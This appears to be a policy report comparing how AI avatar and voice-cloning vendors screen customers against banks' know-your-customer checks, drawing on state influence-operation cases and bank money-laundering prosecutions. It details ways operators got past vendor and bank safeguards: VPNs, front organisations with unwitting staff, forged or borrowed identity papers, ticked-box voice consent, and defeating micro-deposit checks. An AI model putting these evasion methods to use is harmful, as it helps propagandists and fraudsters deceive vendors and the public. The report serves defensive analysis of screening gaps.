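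Synthesia publishes more about the scripts it checks than about its customers. According to *Introducing Futuresafe, our new responsible creation report* (Voica, 2025), Synthesia's automated systems examined about 6.5 million videos in 2024 and removed more than 314,000 pieces of content. Human moderators reviewed nearly 793,000 flagged items and rejected about 139,000, or 18%. Customers filed more than 5,500 appeals and won 21.5% of them. The announcement doesn't include how many enterprise applicants Synthesia verified or refused.

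By 2026 the company considered its older moderation too strict. Voica wrote that it had wrongly blocked some legitimate work, and that customers could now edit and resubmit rejected videos. Diaz-Gomes suggests that a customer whose script begins "The mainstream media won't tell you this, but..." instead offer an overview of different perspectives and of what major outlets have published. This advice helps honest customers who phrased something badly, but an operator who follows it ends up with calmer propaganda that moderators are less likely to recognise.

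Some outside evidence suggests that Synthesia's moderation stops cruder attempts. The Belgian public broadcaster RTBF tested AI video tools and found that Synthesia blocked political propaganda, racist content, investment scams and non-consensual deepfakes, while several rivals generated all of them. The test covered only openly forbidden content. This account of it comes from CCStartup's *Synthesia partners with Cinder to scale moderation before a frame renders* (2026), a flattering article about a business deal.

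HeyGen's *Content Moderation Policy* (2024) prohibits political opinions, campaigning and lobbying on every plan, so HeyGen doesn't have to decide which customers may make political videos. According to Warner's *Meet Lavanya*, HeyGen enforces its rules by searching scripts and transcribed audio for banned words. A complete ban is cheaper than verifying companies, but it also excludes honest campaigners, and it works only if the software detects that a script is political. HeyGen warns that its automated checks "do not establish that every voice or use has been verified or authorized."

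### Copying a face or a voice

Vendors check identity most carefully when a customer copies a real person, but the identity they check is that of the person being copied. In its *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024), HeyGen promises to delete the face data from its consent check as soon as it finishes the comparison, typically within minutes.

That is good for privacy, but it differs from how banks check customers. Under FATF's standard, banks keep identity records for at least five years after a customer leaves, partly so that investigators can use them. HeyGen keeps the face data behind an avatar while the avatar is active and destroys it within 60 days of deletion, at least for customers in Europe. It therefore has little to compare against if a banned person returns a year later under another name.

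In March 2025, Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined the equivalent checks for voices in six products: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with each product, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify required only a ticked box or a similar declaration that the researchers had the legal right to copy the voice. Descript asked them to record a consent statement, but Consumer Reports noted that a customer could easily get around this. Resemble AI also did somewhat better than the other four, though its safeguards weren't foolproof either.

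Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reports that five of the six had safeguards that were easy to bypass. Both counts can be right if the fifth company had a real check that didn't work well.

The researchers also recorded what information each company required from customers. Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked only for a name and an email address, as Claburn reported in The Register. A vendor's consent check is evidently a poor guide to its sign-up check. Descript had one of the better consent checks but one of the weakest sign-ups, while ElevenLabs asked for more at sign-up but accepted a ticked box as proof of consent.

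Consumer Reports designed its test around scammers who copy a stranger's voice, and the design suited that purpose. But its researchers had no hidden sponsor, so the test couldn't show whether vendors would detect one. A vendor could block every unauthorised clone and still sell ready-made voices to a propaganda contractor, which wouldn't need anyone's permission to use them.

Consent checks matter more for campaigns such as Operation Overload, which imitated real academics. If its operators used a commercial voice tool, a reliable check could have stopped them from cloning Ronald Hutton's voice from a recorded lecture. They might still have found another tool, though a less convenient one.

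Progress since the test has been uneven. ElevenLabs still accepts the customer's word for an instant clone. It also blocks clones of hundreds of candidates, elected officials and other high-risk people, but that list probably doesn't include less prominent people, such as a Bristol historian. Consumer Reports had urged vendors to collect card details so that misuse could be traced, according to Jikguard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* (2025), and ElevenLabs now does this for all voice cloning. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* announced a petition asking the US Federal Trade Commission to hold voice-cloning companies accountable for enabling scams and impersonation.

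In the table below, "not disclosed" means the answer isn't in the policies discussed above. The vendor may still run a check it hasn't described. The last two rows show what Consumer Reports found in March 2025, and those companies may have changed their products since.

| Vendor | What sign-up asks for | Identity or company documents | Blocked countries | What needs a higher plan, consent or approval |
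|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesia | No sign-up for a free video; full list for paid plans not disclosed | Verification for enterprise customers, documents not disclosed; nothing disclosed for other plans | Not disclosed | News and politics need an Enterprise plan and a custom avatar; stock avatars in news need written consent |
| HeyGen | Name, email and password; payment details on some plans | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Custom avatars need a consent recording; public figures' voices need written approval; political content banned |
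| ElevenLabs | Contact and payment details for voice cloning | Not disclosed | Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Syria and three regions of Ukraine | Professional clones need a voice check; some other uses may need prior approval |
| Descript (2025) | Name and email | None needed to open an account | Not part of the test | Cloning needed a recorded consent statement |
| Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify (2025) | Name and email | None needed to open an account | Not part of the test | Cloning needed only the customer's own declaration |

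### Stricter checks at general AI laboratories

Some companies that sell general-purpose AI models check certain customers more closely. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, asks selected users to prove their identity with a physical government document, according to the research firm Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. Persona, an identity verification company, runs the checks. Users may be asked for a document when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of a routine integrity or safety check. Forrester noted that Anthropic had not specified which uses would trigger a request. This makes the check harder for an operator to plan around, but also harder for outsiders to judge.

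OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 for developers who want access to some of its more advanced models. One individual completes the check for the organisation by presenting government identification from a supported country. Each identity document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so an operator can't quickly verify many accounts with the same passport. The process links an account to a person but doesn't establish who owns the organisation.

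In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the subsidiary operates, so a Singapore marketing firm with a Chinese parent would be ineligible even if it had a local address, staff and bank card. None of the avatar and voice policies above has a comparable rule. Banks generally look for smaller holdings and trace them to individual people, whereas Anthropic's rule depends on where the parent company is headquartered.

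For the most dangerous capabilities, an AI laboratory may also require an application. OpenAI announced a special access programme with GPT-5 in 2025 to give vetted life-science customers, in fields such as biodefence, a less restricted version of the model. Applicants have to explain what their work is for before OpenAI decides whether to grant access. Few people need such a tool, so reviewing each application is practical. An avatar vendor would have far more applicants if it reviewed everyone who wanted to make a video, but probably not if it reviewed only those who wanted to make political videos.

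The passport and ownership checks would reveal little about Lantern Row. Marta would pass the first, and the agency would pass the second because the research institute is its client, not an owner. An application form that asked who was commissioning the videos might reveal more, but Marta could report only what she knew about her client.

### What a bank would still want to know

Every vendor in the table identifies its customers in some way, which is also a bank's first step. Far fewer verify the information customers give. Synthesia says it does so for enterprise customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI do so for some of their customers. The published rules for the cheaper plans at Synthesia, HeyGen and ElevenLabs give no indication that anyone checks a name against a passport or a company register.

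The clearest omission is identifying the beneficial owner, as no avatar or voice vendor discussed here has disclosed a check on who owns a business customer. Anthropic's ownership rule covers part of this step, but a company that a foreign official secretly controls without holding shares could still satisfy it.

Vendors also seldom ask what a customer wants the service for. They examine each script instead, so they learn the customer's purpose one video at a time and have no stated purpose to compare the videos with. The exceptions concern particular requests. HeyGen must approve the voice of a public figure or political candidate in writing, and ElevenLabs' *Use Policy* allows the company to require prior approval for uses with heightened risks. The same policy's clause on unauthorised government use applies to customers that are government entities, so the company may never notice a ministry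 that buys through a marketing agency.

Synthesia relies largely on the subscription plan, rather than a risk rating, to determine how much checking a customer gets and which subjects the customer may cover. A bank would also consider the customer's country, owners and line of business, and it wouldn't treat a large budget as reassuring in itself. The verification process and higher price of an enterprise contract probably deter amateurs, but a state contractor with a genuine company registration can pass the verification and pay the price.

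Sanctions screening is also missing, at least from the vendors' published rules. ElevenLabs blocks connections from sanctioned places, but this doesn't stop a sanctioned person or company from connecting from somewhere else. Synthesia's contract forbids customers to use its service to support designated terrorist organisations, but this relies on customers to comply, whereas a bank checks each customer's name against the sanctions list. Adding such a check would be relatively cheap, because governments publish their lists free of charge and software can search them in seconds.

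Vendors have developed monitoring further than any other step, since they already read the scripts. HeyGen says it tracks usage from sign-up onwards. It can choose to report prohibited content to legal authorities, and it may suspend people who gave false personal information or worked together through a network of accounts. Its policy doesn't mention warning other vendors, so a banned customer could open an account with a competitor.

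## Who appears as the customer when a state is behind the purchase?

A state that wants an AI tool without having its name on the account needs someone else to sign up. The customer might be an operator hiding which country they work from, a commercial contractor, someone acting for a front organisation, or a person using identity papers that are forged or belong to somebody else. These categories can overlap, since a contractor's staff may also hide their location, but they are worth separating because a check that stops one kind of customer can miss another.

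The most detailed cases come from OpenAI's reports on influence operations it has found among ChatGPT users. Because ChatGPT is a chatbot, these cases apply to avatar and voice vendors only by analogy. OpenAI's accounts of the first two cases below omit the names and payment details the account holders gave, so any claim about what customer screening would have found is partly guesswork.

OpenAI rates the impact of most operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (lowest) to 6 (highest). Category 2 means activity on several platforms without much spread to real communities, and Category 3 means some signs that it reached them. The scale measures how far material spread and does not measure whether it persuaded anyone.

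### An operator who hides a location

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of accounts that very likely originated in Russia. OpenAI doesn't allow access from there, so the operators connected through VPNs. They wrote their prompts in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clue that they were Russian.

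Most of the comments promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel and a website dating from February 2025. The institute ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that rated Russia favorably, and it listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to those experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. ChatGPT had written none of the articles. One, about migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry. Another called Germany's former government the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for "traffic light".

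The same operators worked on Telegram channels. One operator wrote German posts attacking Ukraine and the EU for a channel called Lahme Ente ("lame duck"), and another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. The channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but most of the posts about the institute got few views. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category 3.

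Asking these operators for a name and address would have achieved little, because they could have made both up. Blocking Russian internet addresses had already failed. Verifying identity or residence would have been harder to get past, since an operator with only a Russian passport and a Russian home would have had to show one or the other. But a vendor that refused all Russian passports would also turn away emigrants, many of whom left because they oppose the war, so it would have to ask for proof of residence too.

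Monitoring might also have helped. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 review of how criminals use AI against financial checks, lists a mismatch between a customer's IP address and profile as a warning sign. But a VPN can hide that mismatch. Russian prompts from someone who claims to live in Israel don't show that the claim is false either, because many Israelis speak Russian.

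A document check would therefore probably have stopped the operators from signing up as they did. They would then have had to find someone else to be the customer.

### A contractor with other clients

In October 2024, OpenAI first exposed a Russian operation it calls "Stop News". *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes what the operators did after they returned. OpenAI judged that the activity looked like the work of a marketing company, partly because the same accounts also wrote advertising for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling sites.

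The political work was mostly in French and praised Russia's role in Africa while criticising France and the United States. A smaller share, in English, attacked Ukraine and its supporters. An operator typically pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT, asked for a video script, had the script translated into French, and then asked for a description and hashtags. Some videos featured an AI-generated newsreader, whose appearance changed during 2025. OpenAI's models do not appear to have produced the newsreader, and the company couldn't confirm which service did.

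The operation had a small audience, with about 255,000 views across 50 videos on the YouTube channel and 172 followers on its main Africa-focused X account. In 2024 OpenAI had rated Stop News Category 3, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered its rating to Category 2.

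Of all OpenAI's cases here, Stop News comes closest to the avatar business, because the operators used a chatbot and a synthetic presenter for the same campaign. It also suggests that the presenter's vendor could see much less than OpenAI, which had the Russian source text, the translation requests and the gambling advertisements. The vendor may have received only a finished French script about African politics, which a real news site could also have written.

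If a contractor like this had an office in a permitted country, it could pass most of a bank-style check honestly, as Lantern Row, the hypothetical Lisbon agency, did. But unlike Marta, who didn't know who was paying her client, a contractor that works directly for a government knows where the money comes from.

Asking about purpose is more useful here than it was with Marta. If the vendor asks whom the political videos are for, the contractor has to refuse to answer, tell the truth or lie. A lie may go unnoticed at first, but if it comes out later, the vendor has a simple reason to close the account. It doesn't have to decide whether the videos are misinformation, a judgment Synthesia's chief executive found difficult in the Venezuelan case.

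Sanctions screening would catch a contractor, such as the Moscow company behind Operation Undercut, only if a government had already sanctioned the contractor and it signed up under its own name.

Verification would also make bans harder to evade. An operator banned from an account that required only an email address can return with another one. If the vendor has verified a company and its director, it can recognise both when they return. Other vendors can't, unless somebody tells them. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI links an influence operation exposed by Anthropic to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and credits Anthropic's detailed public report for the connection.

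OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a second apparent contractor, which worked from Iran, also through VPNs. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. One had almost two million Facebook followers.

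NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) names two of the places where the articles appeared: the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site where anyone can post, and Middle East Monitor, a British outlet. NBC News counted at least 21 pieces in Middle East Monitor by four of the invented authors. The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2.

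OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like a campaign for hire, but it couldn't identify the firm, even though it could read the drafts, the pitches and the operators' internal reports. This is a fairly good argument for collecting verified names at sign-up. The counter-argument is that an Iranian firm barred from the service would never have given its own name, so the file might have contained the name of a company in Dubai or Istanbul, but even that would have given investigators a lead.

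### A front organisation with honest staff

The Russian half of the October report covers an operation that OpenAI calls Dark Clark. Its operators ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. They controlled it through an invented woman, "Mia Clark". Lautman (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that they used her name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work.

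The centre published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. OpenAI found that the staff in Latin America apparently "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation".

The operation also had a cruder side. With ChatGPT's help, the operators forged documents that were supposed to look leaked and wrote scripts for people to record as audio. A few of these stories travelled so widely that officials publicly denied them. Much of this work was meant to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

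The hoax that travelled furthest began in May 2026, when the operators, by their own account, emailed schools in Lima from an address that appeared to belong to the regional education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

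OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5, the first operation it had disrupted at that level. NPR attributes the rating to the politician's public response. The operators' reports are unreliable evidence of their success, because OpenAI found the operators taking credit for events they had nothing to do with.

Screening AI customers would not have prevented the Peruvian hoax, which needed little more than a convincing email address. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it to make campaign material. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that taking this shortcut with their reports "helped get them caught".

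The ChatGPT accounts belonged to people who appeared to be in Russia, and there is no public evidence that the centre's Latin American staff ever bought an AI tool for it. But they could easily have done so. For example, the centre could have asked a researcher in Lima to subscribe to an avatar video service.

She would connect from Peru, so a block on Russian addresses wouldn't affect her. Her passport would be genuine and her face would match it. She would pay with her own card and claim the expense back. If asked what the videos were for, she would truthfully say they were about Indian communities in Latin America.

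If the vendor insisted on a custom avatar, a Peruvian researcher who had never heard of her employer's real sponsors could record her own consent on her laptop. Synthesia has argued that custom avatars help viewers see who is behind a political message, but viewers of these videos would see the researcher rather than the sponsors.

Better passport scanning or face matching would not change this result, because an identity check establishes only whether people are who they claim to be, and she is who she claims to be. To learn more, the vendor has to ask who controls the organisation she is buying for, known as its beneficial owner.

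Identifying who owned or controlled the customer would have been the due diligence step most likely to expose the Social Research Center. Banks usually begin by looking for large shareholders, but a research centre may not have any. They then look for someone who controls the organisation in another way and, if they find nobody, record its most senior manager. At the Social Research Center, both of these steps lead to Mia Clark, a fictitious person who managed staff by email and had no passport. The operators would have had to forge one, put a real person in her place, or give up the subscription.

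Screening works only if the vendor treats the centre as the customer. On a $19 plan, the centre's researcher could sign up as an individual and never mention her employer.

The check would be much weaker against a real person in Mia Clark's place. The operators could have hired a local director as unsuspecting as the rest of the staff. The vendor would then have had to ask where the centre's money came from, and the answer might not have helped much. OpenAI noticed possible links between Dark Clark and Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations, but couldn't establish that the same organisation ran both. Lautman relays an investigation by the journalism group Forbidden Stories, based on leaked documents, which found that Russia's foreign intelligence service took over Politology. The service allegedly used two Russian companies to hide its part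 in the funding. If so, tracing the money back one step would have led only to a business.

The International Burke Institute might have posed a similar problem for a vendor. OpenAI found signs that a handful of real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. If one of them had applied for an avatar account, the vendor would have been checking a genuine resident of a permitted country.

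Even so, the institute was a much less convincing front than the Social Research Center. An analyst who spent an hour on the institute's website, or wrote to one of its supposed experts, would probably have rejected it. An analyst who spent the same time checking the Center would have found real articles by real researchers, who would have answered their email.

### Forged and borrowed papers

There seems to be no published case of an influence operation using forged identity documents to pass an AI vendor's identity check. The most likely reason is that vendors rarely ask for identity documents. State agents may well be willing to use forged ones. *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* (Martin, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a man with identity document fraud as well as with acting as a Russian agent. Those charges concern surveillance, not propaganda,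 and no court has ruled on them.

The best evidence on forgery comes from finance. Officials in one country told FATF that criminals were combining stolen identity documents with their own details to create "hybrid" identities, which they used to open bank accounts and get past facial recognition. FATF doesn't say how many accounts they opened or what share of attempts failed, so the evidence shows that the method can work but not how often.

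The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) assessed 17 tools for swapping faces and eight for deceiving live camera checks. Only five of the face-swapping tools could work in real time, and only three of those could connect directly to a live identity check. These figures come from the tools' own websites and documentation. The researchers did not test the claims, and sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

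The findings on the camera tools were somewhat reassuring. Most struggled when a check asked the person to do something unpredictable, and most seemed unable to beat modern systems reliably, though the researchers did not test them against every commercial product. In the report's summary, the researchers warn that some face-swapping tools can already undermine remote identity checks, but their detailed findings support only the narrower claim that a few tools might succeed against some checks under favourable conditions.

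But the researchers collected these tools between July 2024 and April 2025, and AI video has improved a lot since then. The World Economic Forum expected more realistic face swaps within 12 to 15 months. It also cites iProov's figure of a 783% rise in one kind of attack during 2024 and Jumio's figure of an 88% rise in 2025. Both companies sell identity verification, and neither figure measures how many attacks succeeded.

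An operator can also keep applying until a forged identity passes. If a forged identity passes one check in twenty and the vendor doesn't connect the attempts, a patient operator will probably get an account within a few weeks. Vendors therefore need to keep some record of earlier applicants so they can recognise a forger who comes back.

FATF describes a bank that noticed a company's payments were odd in volume, timing and amount, and asked for photographs of the company's premises. The bank's software found that the background of the pictures closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. The forgery may have looked convincing on its own, but the bank caught it because the payments had raised suspicion and the bank still had the earlier document. A vendor that soon deletes the face data from its checks, as HeyGen does, can't make this kind of comparison.

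In one of FATF's fraud cases, criminals broadcast a fake news report in which synthetic imitations of well-known anchors promoted shares in a fraudulent company. They had bought the software from a foreign supplier. They also used deepfakes and synthetic identities to open cryptocurrency wallets, which made it harder for the authorities to find out who ultimately owned the money. FATF doesn't name the supplier or describe any check the supplier made on the buyer. The case shows that a group able to buy synthetic news video may also be able to fake an identity check.

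Borrowed identity documents are harder to detect than forged ones. If a student rents out a passport and appears on camera for ten minutes, the document is real and the face is live. Checking beneficial ownership doesn't help either, because the student opens a personal account rather than a company one. Banks face the same problem with people who lend their accounts to money launderers. The vendor's best chance is probably to notice several supposedly unrelated customers using the same device, which is another of FATF's warning signs.

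### What each disguise costs

A supporter of screening could accept all of this and still argue that each disguise costs money, takes time and leaves traces.

| Who opens the account | What a full check would force the operator to obtain | Traces this would leave | Step most likely to expose the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator hiding a location | Papers and proof of residence from a permitted country | Connections, language or payments that don't fit the claimed home | Verifying identity and address |
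| Commercial contractor | A registered company and a false account of its clients | Company filings, other customers, a provable lie | Asking about purpose, then monitoring |
| Front organisation | A legal entity, a believable person in charge and an explanation of its funding | Salaries, donations, staff who can talk | Finding the beneficial owner |
| Person with forged or borrowed papers | A new identity for each account | Reused images, shared devices, the person who lent the papers | Verification for forgeries; monitoring for borrowed papers |

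Price alone would not deter a determined state. World Economic Forum researchers found that the commercial camera tools cost between about $10 and $3,000, and three others were free. A front organisation with a payroll costs far more, but the people behind the Social Research Center were already paying salaries for other reasons, so having an employee buy a subscription would have added almost nothing to their costs.

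Screening would therefore hinder low-budget operations most. A marketing company making videos that average about 5,000 views might decide that registering a new company after every ban wasn't worth the trouble. OpenAI's ratings suggest that such an operation is also less harmful, since OpenAI put Stop News in Category 2 and Dark Clark in Category 5. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern. But OpenAI has exposed about 30 influence operations, and it finds that those that place material in real news outlets tend to reach more people than those that rely on fake accounts. Getting into real outlets usually takes patience and money, which can also go toward a better disguise.

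The traces are a stronger argument than the cost. Lautman describes a July 2026 investigation by the research group INPACT, which found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions linked to a man coordinating Politology's work in the Central African Republic. INPACT did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark, but the invoices tied them to a particular person in a Russian influence network. No avatar or voice case in the public record includes such a link.

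Involving more people also creates more witnesses. An operator working alone behind a VPN may leave a vendor with only an email address. If the researcher in Lima had opened the account, investigators could have used the vendor's file to find someone with no reason to protect the operation. She couldn't have told them who Mia Clark really was, but she could have shown them which bank account her salary came from.

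## How did launderers and influence operators get past banks' checks?

Banks are better equipped to screen customers than avatar and voice vendors are. The law requires them to do it, they employ trained staff for it, and they can see where money comes from. Launderers still get through, and influence operators have too. The lesson for vendors depends on why the checks failed. If a bank never had the information it needed to recognise a bad customer, a vendor that copied its checks would probably miss the same customer. But the checks may have been good enough if the bank had the information and kept the customer anyway.

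The most detailed accounts come from criminal cases, because a bank that pleads guilty has to admit things it would otherwise keep private. These cases aren't a fair sample, because prosecutors need proof that somebody at the bank knew or chose not to look, and a bank that was fooled has usually committed no crime. Guilty pleas therefore probably make deliberate failures look more common than they are.

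### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

The Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, had a lucrative business serving customers from outside Estonia, including from Russia. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's December 2022 announcement, *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*, the branch attracted these customers by letting them move large sums "with little, if any, oversight". Between 2008 and 2016, it sent $160 billion through American banks on their behalf. That figure covers all of these customers' payments through those banks, so it includes an unknown amount of legitimate money.

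Customers used shell companies, which have little or no business of their own, to hide who owned the money. Banks are supposed to look past such companies to find the beneficial owner. In Estonia this check had little chance of working, because some of the branch's employees conspired with customers to conceal what the transactions were for. A longer form or a better company register wouldn't have helped much against that.

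Danske's branch could send dollars only through accounts it held with American banks. The banks required information about the branch's customers, its controls against money laundering and its monitoring of transactions, and Danske knew that they would refuse or close the accounts if they didn't get it.

By February 2014 at the latest, Danske also knew from internal audits, regulators and a whistleblower inside the bank that some of the non-resident customers were making highly suspicious and potentially criminal transactions. It also knew that the branch's controls fell short of Danske's own standards. Danske nevertheless lied to the American banks about the controls and the customers to keep its access to dollars. It pleaded guilty almost nine years later and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

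The American banks, by contrast, had asked sensible questions, and another bank had answered them falsely. The size of the payments did give them one reason for doubt. The branch's non-resident customers sent an average of about $18 billion a year through the United States, while the branch's country had an entire economy of roughly $25 billion a year. But several banks handled the payments, and each could see only its own share.

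### TD Bank

The main failure at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, was in monitoring. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) reports that the bank and its parent company pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion. One of the charges was conspiring to fail to maintain a lawful programme against money laundering.

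TD had software to flag suspicious transactions, but the bank excluded most transactions from it, including domestic electronic transfers and most cheques. Prosecutors calculated that between January 2018 and April 2024 TD did not monitor about $18.3 trillion in transactions, or 92% of its total volume. A customer who passed every identity check could have repeatedly laundered money through these unmonitored transactions without triggering an alert.

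TD Bank saved money by not keeping its checks up to date. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*, the bank failed to update its programme to address known risks from January 2014 to October 2023, while senior executives prioritised a "flat cost paradigm" and customer convenience. The paradigm restricted spending on controls against money laundering, according to a Justice Department official's remarks summarised in Legal Newsline's *TD Bank pleads guilty in $1.8B resolution over money laundering violations* (2024).

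TD's experience shows that a bank can lack information because of its incentives. TD's executives wouldn't pay for wider coverage, so the software never produced alerts that investigators could have followed up. An outsider looking only at an individual case might conclude that the bank hadn't known.

Some TD employees knew about the laundering. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that a drug trafficking group bribed employees and laundered more than $470 million in cash. A separate scheme sent tens of millions of dollars to Colombia. Employees can notice things that software misses, such as the same person arriving with bags of cash, but a launderer can pay them to keep quiet.

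### Stolen Americans

The Internet Research Agency was a Russian company that ran fake American social media accounts around the 2016 presidential election. It needed banks to buy advertisements and pay small bills in the United States without appearing to be Russian. The U.S. Department of Justice's (2018) indictment of the agency and its staff describes how they allegedly did this.

The agency's staff took the Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses of real Americans without their knowledge and used them to open accounts at an American bank that the indictment calls "Bank 1". Prosecutors listed four of these accounts, all opened in the summer of 2016. For three of the four victims, the staff also opened a PayPal account on about the same day.

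PayPal used bank account numbers to verify its users' identities, so the agency's staff bought card and bank account numbers from online sellers. The indictment lists 14 of these numbers, from six financial institutions. The staff also obtained fake driving licences to keep accounts open at PayPal and at cryptocurrency exchanges.

One of the sellers was Richard Pinedo, a Californian who ran a website called Auction Essistance. His plea document, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of the Offense* (2018), explains how he defeated the check at a large, unnamed payment company. The company made tiny deposits into the bank account that a new user had entered and asked the user to state the amounts, which only someone with access to the account should have known. Pinedo told his buyers the amounts, so they passed the check.

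The payment company had therefore tested whether its user could find out what was on a bank statement, not whether the user owned the account. Pinedo had opened some of the bank accounts in his own name and bought others from people online. Many of those he bought had been opened with stolen identities, and he admitted that he deliberately avoided learning about this. He made tens of thousands of dollars by selling hundreds of account numbers.

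Pinedo pleaded guilty to identity fraud. The Hill's *Calif. man ensnared in Mueller probe sentenced to 6 months in prison* reports that he was sentenced to six months in prison and six months of home detention. The Associated Press described his help to the Russian campaign as unwitting. He knew that many of his buyers were abroad, but he sold to anyone who wanted to get past a payment company's security, including the Russian operators.

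Once the accounts were open, their owners gave the banks little reason for suspicion, since a small campaign group or a part-time marketer might have had similar statements. They paid for Facebook advertisements and for buttons, flags and banners for political rallies. They also charged American merchants and websites, usually between $25 and $50, for a promotion on a popular fake page.

American Banker's *Mueller indictment says Russians used PayPal to buy Facebook ads* similarly suggests that an ad bought through PayPal under a stolen American identity was unlikely to raise any alarm. Members of Congress had criticised Facebook for not becoming suspicious of US election ads paid for in roubles, but these PayPal purchases lacked that warning sign. Some of the PayPal accounts were in the names of invented Americans who also had social media profiles, so an analyst who looked up the account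 holder online might have been reassured to find what seemed to be a politically active citizen.

The agency paid for other political advertisements with Russian bank accounts and credit cards, which it often registered in the names of the same invented Americans. The indictment doesn't explain how the agency got cards in those names. Pinedo admitted his part in court, but the charges against the Russian defendants remain allegations.

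### RT and the investor who didn't exist

A few years later, RT, the Russian state broadcaster, allegedly took the opposite approach and sent money to an American company whose founders ran its bank account under their own names. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) charges two RT employees, Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva, with conspiring to launder money and to violate the US law that requires agents of foreign principals to register. It refers to the company only as "U.S. Company-1". CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* matched the details to Tenet Media, of Nashville, Tennessee, using state records.

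Tenet published videos by well-known right-wing commentators. It launched publicly in November 2023, and by the indictment ten months later, it had posted nearly 2,000 videos with more than 16 million views on YouTube alone. Prosecutors say about $9.7 million came from abroad between October 2023 and August 2024, nearly 90% of all deposits into the company's account. About $8.7 million went to the production companies of three commentators.

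The cover story was a rich European named Eduard Grigoriann. Before signing, one commentator repeatedly asked for evidence about him and received a one-page profile of an "accomplished finance professional" who had supposedly worked for a multinational bank in Brussels and France. The bank's American affiliate later told investigators it had no record of him. The commentator objected only to the profile's mention of "social justice", and he signed after further negotiations.

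That exchange was an amateur version of customer due diligence. The commentator asked who was paying and why, as a bank would, but he accepted a document from the person he was asking about. FATF's standard requires reliable, independent sources for this reason. The operators were so careless that an independent check would probably have exposed them. "Grigoriann" once joined a video call an hour early, apparently because he confused Paris time with Moscow time, and a supposed assistant kept misspelling his surname.

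Tenet's contract was with a British company that had no website, but the roughly 30 transfers to Tenet all came from seven other companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius. The three Turkish companies gave the same address in an Istanbul office building. The company in Mauritius seemed to have two websites with nearly identical names, one for agricultural products and the other for digital marketing.

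Many of the transfers were labeled as payments for electronics. In March 2024 one of the Turkish companies sent Tenet $318,800 with a note that mentioned an iPhone 15 Pro Max. That would buy more than 200 of the phones at the American retail price, but Tenet made videos and didn't sell phones. Tenet's own invoices were for staff, commentators and commissions.

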